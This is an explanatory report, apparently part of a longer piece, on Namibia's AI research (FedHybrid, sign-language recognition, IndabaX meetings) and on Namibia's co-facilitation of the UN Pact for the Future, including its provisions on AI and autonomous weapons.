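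The Namibian's *Powering Africa's First Solar Ai Research Hub* reported in October 2025 that NUST "is partnering" to develop the cluster, but that the parties were still in "advanced discussions". Graig's *Better solar R&D on the way* calls the partnership "pending". Neither mentions a budget or an opening date, and no signed agreement appears to have followed.

### Research at home and abroad

One of NUST's best-known recent pieces of AI research is FedHybrid, a system that looks for attacks on networks of connected devices. Jovita Shiweda, a part-time lecturer, won the best poster award for it at the 2026 Deep Learning Indaba, Africa's main machine-learning gathering, against more than 200 other submissions. FedHybrid uses federated learning, in which each site trains a model on its own data and shares only the model's updates, usually as a set of numbers. A central server combines these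 updates into a better model without seeing the raw data. NUST's *Taking Namibia's AI Story to Lagos, Nigeria* reports the prize but no detection rates, so it is hard to judge how well the system works.

Alfred Johannes, a master's student in data science at NUST, is working on a system that recognises Namibian Sign Language in live video and translates it, a problem that foreign companies are less likely to solve. The system tracks the positions of the signer's joints and also takes the face into account, which matters because facial expressions carry part of the grammar in many sign languages. Tracking joints lets a model ignore clothing and background, which should help when there are few recordings to learn from.

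Data is also scarce in other Namibian research. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024), a survey of work across the continent, describes a preliminary study on forecasting gender-based violence. The researchers used a dataset with some Namibian records from Kaggle, a website where people share data, and recommended that Namibia compare several algorithms on the problem. Such forecasts would need caution because many victims never go to the police, so a model trained on official records could miss places where violence goes unreported.

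Lameck Amugongo, who criticised the readiness assessment, is harder to count as part of Namibia's research base. He studied at NUST and its predecessor, earned a doctorate in cancer science at Manchester and returned to NUST as a lecturer. By June 2023 he was also a research associate at the Technical University of Munich's institute for AI ethics (Amugongo, 2023, *Designing and Implementing Responsible AI*). Two years later, he was affiliated with the German drug company Boehringer Ingelheim.

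His work there includes *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review. Retrieval-augmented generation is a way to make a language model's answers more reliable. The system searches a chosen collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the question before the model answers. The review examines which datasets, methods and tests researchers have used for this in medicine, because nobody had a systematic picture of them. The technique could suit Namibia, since a clinic could supply the national treatment guidelines without paying anyone to retrain a model. But the paper counts as German research, and Amugongo's career suggests that training specialists won't be enough if the best jobs are elsewhere.

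### IndabaX Namibia

IndabaX Namibia, a local offshoot of the Deep Learning Indaba, is the country's main AI meeting. It has run since 2018, and NUST hosts it. According to the Deep Learning Indaba (2023), the two-day programme in July 2023 included a panel on an AI strategy for Namibia, a keynote on how ChatGPT works, a talk on language technology for African languages with little data, robotics workshops and a hackathon. The speakers included a UNESCO official and the head of Telecom Namibia.

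The 2025 IndabaX meeting ran from 30 July to 1 August and had 100 attendees, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *IndabaX* (2025). NUST's *Deep Learning IndabaX Leads AI Conversations* (2025) describes four panels, on cybersecurity, public participation, women in AI and the role of students. Ndinelago Nashandi, a NUST software engineering lecturer who chaired the organising committee, asked government and companies for money, mentors and infrastructure.

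In the 2026 hackathon, teams had to build an AI agent that combined rangeland and pasture data with live weather data to advise farmers on grazing. Nine teams entered and seven reached the final. The winners, Farm Command, received N$6,000, and the three prizes totalled N$12,000, well under US$1,000. Johannes won the poster competition and a paid trip to the 2027 Deep Learning Indaba in South Africa. According to NUST (2026), the mobile operator MTC was the main sponsor, the Deep Learning Indaba also contributed money, and a data analyst paid for the third prize.

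These are small sums for the country's main AI gathering. By comparison, two young Namibians who developed their study chatbot, Yyeni AI, in NUST's innovation hub won $100,000 in a global competition run by the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei has also promised to train 1,000 Namibians in information technology over five years. Because local funders are offering much less, foreign money and equipment could easily shape which tools Namibians learn to build with.

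Nashandi's group is preparing Namibia's first team for the 2027 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school pupils, and is still looking for sponsors. Preparing the team would give the organisers a reason to find and teach talented teenagers before university, though a few pupils won't change the supply of specialists by themselves.

### Ethics and safety

Most Namibian work relevant to AI ethics concerns privacy, language and culture. Shiweda's system keeps personal data where it is, and the 2023 IndabaX had a workshop on responsible data collection. Heike Winschiers-Theophilus holds NUST's UNESCO Chair in designing digital technology with Indigenous people. According to NUST, her research helps communities record and share their heritage on their own terms. Her work addresses the complaint at the 2023 UNESCO meeting that foreign developers know little about Namibian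 cultures.

Research on keeping highly capable AI systems under human control is much harder to find. The 2023 IndabaX programme has no session on it, and NUST's accounts of the 2025 and 2026 meetings don't mention any. That is understandable, since Namibia buys its most capable systems from abroad. Testing those systems before a hospital or power company relies on them is probably more urgent for the country, as the readiness assessment recommended for critical infrastructure.

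Namibia needs people who can do that testing and regulators who understand the results. Amugongo and Asino argue in *How Should Namibia Approach the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that policymakers need a basic grasp of how AI works and rules that can change with the technology. NUST's new graduates are the obvious people to help, since the university says they will be able to evaluate AI systems as well as build them. Its short descriptions of the two degrees don't mention ethics, though individual modules may cover it.

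## What did Namibia do in negotiating the UN Pact for the Future?

Namibia's most prominent piece of diplomacy in these years was only partly about AI. From October 2022 to September 2024, its ambassador to the UN, Neville Gertze, and his German counterpart, Antje Leendertse, led the work on the Pact for the Future, an agreement with 56 action points on everything from development finance to reform of the Security Council. Other ambassadors negotiated the Pact's two annexes. One annex, the Global Digital Compact, contains most of what governments agreed about AI, so it is easy to give Namibia credit that belongs to Sweden and Zambia. Dennis Francis, then President of the General Assembly, named the three pairs in a letter of 10 October 2023, which the United Nations (2023) published:

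| Text | Ambassadors in charge | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pact for the Future | Neville Gertze (Namibia), Antje Leendertse (Germany) | Development, security, technology, young people, UN reform |
| Global Digital Compact | Anna Karin Eneström (Sweden), Chola Milambo (Zambia) | Digital access, data, internet governance, AI |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Brian Wallace (Jamaica), Yoka Brandt (Netherlands) | The interests of people not yet born |

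### How the negotiation worked

The UN calls these ambassadors co-facilitators. They write drafts, listen to objections and look for wording that all 193 member states can accept, rather than arguing for their own countries.

Csaba Kőrösi, Francis's predecessor, appointed Gertze and Leendertse on 18 October 2022, and they spent the next few months asking governments what they expected from the summit that would adopt the Pact. In a letter of 4 January, they promised to consult openly and hear as many views as possible (United Nations, 2023). An invitation then called all ambassadors to a three-hour session on 14 February, to be broadcast live (United Nations, 2023). SWP's *Germany and Namibia as Co‑leads for the United Nations* (2023), an analysis from a German foreign-policy institute, warned at the time that geopolitical tensions would make the task difficult.

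States spent much of 2023 deciding what the summit should cover. That August, Gertze and Leendertse put their final draft of the decision under a "silence procedure", according to another United Nations (2023) letter. Under this procedure, a draft stands unless a state objects by a deadline, which in this case was 6 p.m. on 18 August. A state that objects "breaks silence", and the talks resume. The procedure avoids a meeting and puts the burden on the objector, so a government with only mild doubts may prefer to stay quiet. The General Assembly adopted the decision on 1 September.

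Gertze and Leendertse then wrote the "zero draft", the first full version of the text. They described it in a joint speech to students in New York, published as Gertze and Leendertse (2024), *Keynote on the Summit of the Future*. They condensed about 660 pages of ideas from 83 states and groups of states, along with almost 400 submissions from civil society, into 20 pages. Governments began negotiating the draft in January 2024 and proposed so many changes that it grew to 242 pages. By late March the two ambassadors were taking delegations through it a second time. Revised drafts followed in May, July and August.

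Co-facilitators probably have the most influence when they decide which 3% of the submissions goes into the first draft, because later proposals have to compete with wording that is already there.

The Compact went through the same steps on a separate timetable. Rwanda and Sweden led the early consultations, including a session on AI on 25 May 2023, and Zambia replaced Rwanda that October, according to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. Eneström and Milambo circulated their zero draft on 1 April 2024, according to the covering letter (United Nations, 2024). Negotiations on the Pact had begun more than two months earlier. Gertze and Leendertse said they coordinated closely with the other two pairs.

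Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) describes how, in the last weeks, states broke the silence procedure on successive drafts. Thomas Zahneisen, the acting head of Germany's mission, did Leendertse's job in the final stage, so Gertze may have been the only one of the pair who worked on the text to the end. Philémon Yang, who had just succeeded Francis, released the final drafts on the eve of the summit.

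### The Russian amendment

When the Summit of the Future opened in New York on 22 September 2024, the Pact was not certain to pass. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had prepared one speech for approval, one for rejection and one in case the outcome was unclear, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*.

Sergey Vershinin, a Russian deputy foreign minister, argued that there was nothing to adopt because the Assembly had decided in 2022 that members should agree on the Pact in advance by consensus, and several delegations had not accepted the text. He then introduced an amendment, on behalf of Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua, to stress that the UN must not interfere in countries' internal affairs, that governments should make its decisions and that it should avoid duplicating work.

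The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Such a motion goes to an immediate vote after two speakers on each side. Mexico and Cameroon spoke in favour, and Venezuela and Belarus spoke against. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024). North Korea, Iran, Sudan and Syria joined the amendment's three sponsors in voting against the motion, while China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Namibia and Germany both voted for it.

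The 143 countries voted to drop the amendment, not to adopt the Pact. The Assembly adopted the Pact straight afterwards without a vote, as the library entry for UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) confirms. ABC News reported that all 54 African countries opposed Russia's amendment, but Sudan voted against the motion to drop it and Algeria abstained.

Vershinin also attacked the coordinators of the talks, saying that delegations had never sat down together to negotiate the text paragraph by paragraph and that the coordinators had included provisions "dictated to them mainly by Western countries". The first charge is hard to reconcile with the two readings that Gertze and Leendertse described, and Mexico's delegate also spoke of many rounds of negotiation. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–23 September 2024* (2024) notes that many rounds took place behind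 closed doors. This and the late release of the final drafts gave Vershinin some grounds for complaint.

His point about non-interference is partly right. The Pact's chapter on peace and security affirms the sovereign equality and territorial integrity of states but has no separate line on non-interference. It does cite a 1970 UN declaration on friendly relations between states, which includes that principle.

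### AI in the Pact and the Compact

The adopted texts appear together in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*. The Pact's main commitments on AI are in Action 27 and concern weapons. Governments agreed to speed up talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. A group of government experts holds the talks, and the aim is "to develop an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. Governments also recognised that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons. They agreed only to continue assessing the risks and possible opportunities of other military uses of AI.

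The phrase about not prejudging the instrument's nature let supporters and opponents of a treaty accept the same sentence. Co-facilitators hope for such wording, though it postpones the main disagreement. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, responded that the instrument must be legally binding and ensure meaningful human control over the use of force.

The Pact has only general language on civilian AI and leaves the details to the Compact. There, governments committed to establishing an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from all regions, to assess the technology's effects, risks and opportunities. They also committed to starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and others, on the margins of existing UN meetings. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can impose rules on companies or countries.

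Other parts of the Compact are closer to Namibia's own concerns. Governments promised to support locally generated data and diverse languages, and to help developing countries obtain computing power, training data and open AI models. They committed no specific sum, but asked Guterres to propose voluntary ways to pay for this, taking into account an earlier recommendation for a Global Fund on AI. They also named the UNESCO Recommendation as one of the frameworks to take into account.

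### What followed from the AI commitments

The Compact left the design of the panel and the dialogue to two new co-facilitators. These were the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *Who is Training the Workforce on AI Competency?*, an opinion piece in The Namibian, Obiudo (2026) called it "a genuine shift". Two civil society coalitions from the global South had asked more of it in an earlier joint statement, published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital-policy organisation. They complained that a few American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and that earlier summits had failed to tackle such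 problems. They wanted publicly owned computing power that researchers in poorer countries could use, and a moratorium on selling or using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The dialogue can't order either measure, but it gives these groups a regular place to ask for them. Governments will review the whole Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

Autonomous weapons are discussed in separate talks. The UN General Assembly's later resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* asked that discussions of military AI in general complement those talks. Another General Assembly resolution, on military AI, repeats the Pact's phrase about "possible opportunities throughout their life cycle". Diplomats evidently reused language from the text that Namibia and Germany had steered through negotiations.

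On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft a text. They did not settle whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Two years after the summit, governments still disagree about this question, which Action 27 left open. The Pact may have helped by committing them to an instrument of some kind, but the talks had begun more than a decade earlier.

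### Why Namibia, and what did it gain?

UN documents give no reason for choosing Namibia in particular. Francis's letter cites gender balance and geographical representation, and Kőrösi's spokesperson had mentioned the same considerations in the United Nations' *Noon Briefing Highlights* (2022). A man from southern Africa and a woman from Europe met both criteria, but so would many other pairs. All three chosen pairs also joined a rich country with a developing one. Private lobbying may have mattered too.

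Namibia's clearest gain was attention. The Namibian's *Namibia-Germany partnership to lead high-level UN summit* reported that Francis planned a four-day visit to Namibia in June 2024, including an address to parliament. President Nangolo Mbumba, who had taken office after Hage Geingob's death that February, spoke in the summit's opening segment alongside the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz. In his speech, Mbumba warned against the misuse of AI, biotechnology and geo-engineering. A year later, Annalena Baerbock, by then President of the General Assembly, praised Namibia's "crucial role", according to the United Nations' *Readout of the President of the General Assembly’s meeting* (2025). Her praise also covered a project of her own government, since she had been Germany's foreign minister during the summit.

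Some Namibians were less pleased, and President Nangolo Mbumba said at a press briefing on 17 October that he had received letters asking why Namibia had taken on the role at all (Mbumba 2024, *Remarks by His Excellency Dr. Nangolo Mbumba*). He replied that Namibia "did not negotiate any legally-binding agreement" and that neither the Pact nor its annexes impose legal obligations on the government. Vershinin had criticised the Pact in New York on almost the same grounds, calling it "simply a declaration". Mbumba still asked the prime minister to see how Namibian policies could fit the Pact better.

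### Working with the former colonial power

Germany ruled Namibia as German South West Africa from 1884 to 1915. Between 1904 and 1908, its forces killed tens of thousands of Herero and Nama people in what the German government now calls a genocide. In May 2021, negotiators for the two governments initialled a joint declaration in which Germany acknowledged the genocide and promised €1.1 billion over 30 years, mostly for development projects. Many Herero and Nama leaders rejected it, saying that the governments had excluded their chosen representatives from the talks and that development aid was no substitute for reparations.

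This dispute remained unresolved throughout the negotiation of the Pact. In January 2024, as governments began work on the zero draft, Geingob publicly condemned Germany for backing Israel against South Africa's genocide case at the International Court of Justice, and cited the killings in Namibia. Gertze and Leendertse kept working together. In September, Mbumba said that the shared history had not hindered the two countries in leading the summit, according to NAMPA's *Namibia and Germany’s shared history does not hinder Pact of the Future* (2024). Scholz told the Assembly that they had worked together "as friends".

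The partnership gave Mbumba frequent access to German leaders. Within three weeks of the summit, he had discussed the declaration with Scholz in Hamburg and the countries' "difficult past" with President Frank-Walter Steinmeier in Berlin. He called the document a declaration on "Genocide, Apology and Reparations", although the German government has avoided the word "reparations". There is little sign that this access sped up the negotiations. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany and Namibia* (2026) still described them as ongoing in March 2026, nearly five years after the declaration was initialled.

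Cooperation in New York may have made the argument over the genocide slightly easier to conduct. Or it may have helped Germany more, by showing the two governments as partners while many descendants of the victims still opposed the deal. The public record doesn't show which.

### Was the Pact any good?

Guterres, the Pact's most enthusiastic supporter, told the summit that the Compact contained the first "truly universal agreement" on the international governance of AI. However, Vershinin had warned that without the amendment Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus on both texts, especially on disarmament, human rights and the role of non-governmental organisations. Scholz called the Pact a compass pointing towards cooperation, and the German Federal Government's *For a better present and future* (2024) credits it with starting reforms in international finance and the Security Council.

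Others thought the Pact too cautious. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, found some "good ideas" in it but not the overhaul Guterres had originally wanted, the Kyiv Post reported. Unnamed diplomats called the text "lukewarm" and "disappointing", according to TAG24's *UN adopts pact promising to build "brighter future" for humanity*. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, welcomed the Compact as a starting point for digital governance that includes poorer countries, but said the summit's results as a whole lacked ambition.

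These criticisms are fair, but they apply to the negotiating method as much as to the drafters. When any of 193 governments can delay a text by breaking silence, the text usually ends up close to what the most reluctant of them will accept. For AI, the result was a panel, a dialogue and more talks about weapons, and different co-facilitators probably could not have got much more.

### Did Namibia shape the wording on AI?

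There is no direct evidence that Namibia shaped the panel or the dialogue. Both are in the Compact, which Sweden and Zambia were responsible for. Gertze could have influenced it through the regular coordination between the pairs, but nothing public shows that he did. The Compact's passages on local data and languages resemble what Namibia had asked for at home and in the Windhoek Statement, but Zambia had also accepted that statement, and many developing countries ask for the same things.

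Action 27 is a better candidate, because Namibia was formally responsible for the Pact. Gertze and Leendertse decided what went into successive drafts, so they must have had some say in how the compromise on autonomous weapons was worded. But they described themselves as "bound by neutrality", and the compromise reads like the work of neutral drafters, since it leaves open the point on which governments disagreed. No draft or diplomat's account tracing a phrase to Gertze or his team appears to have been made public, so the wording can't be credited to Namibia in particular.
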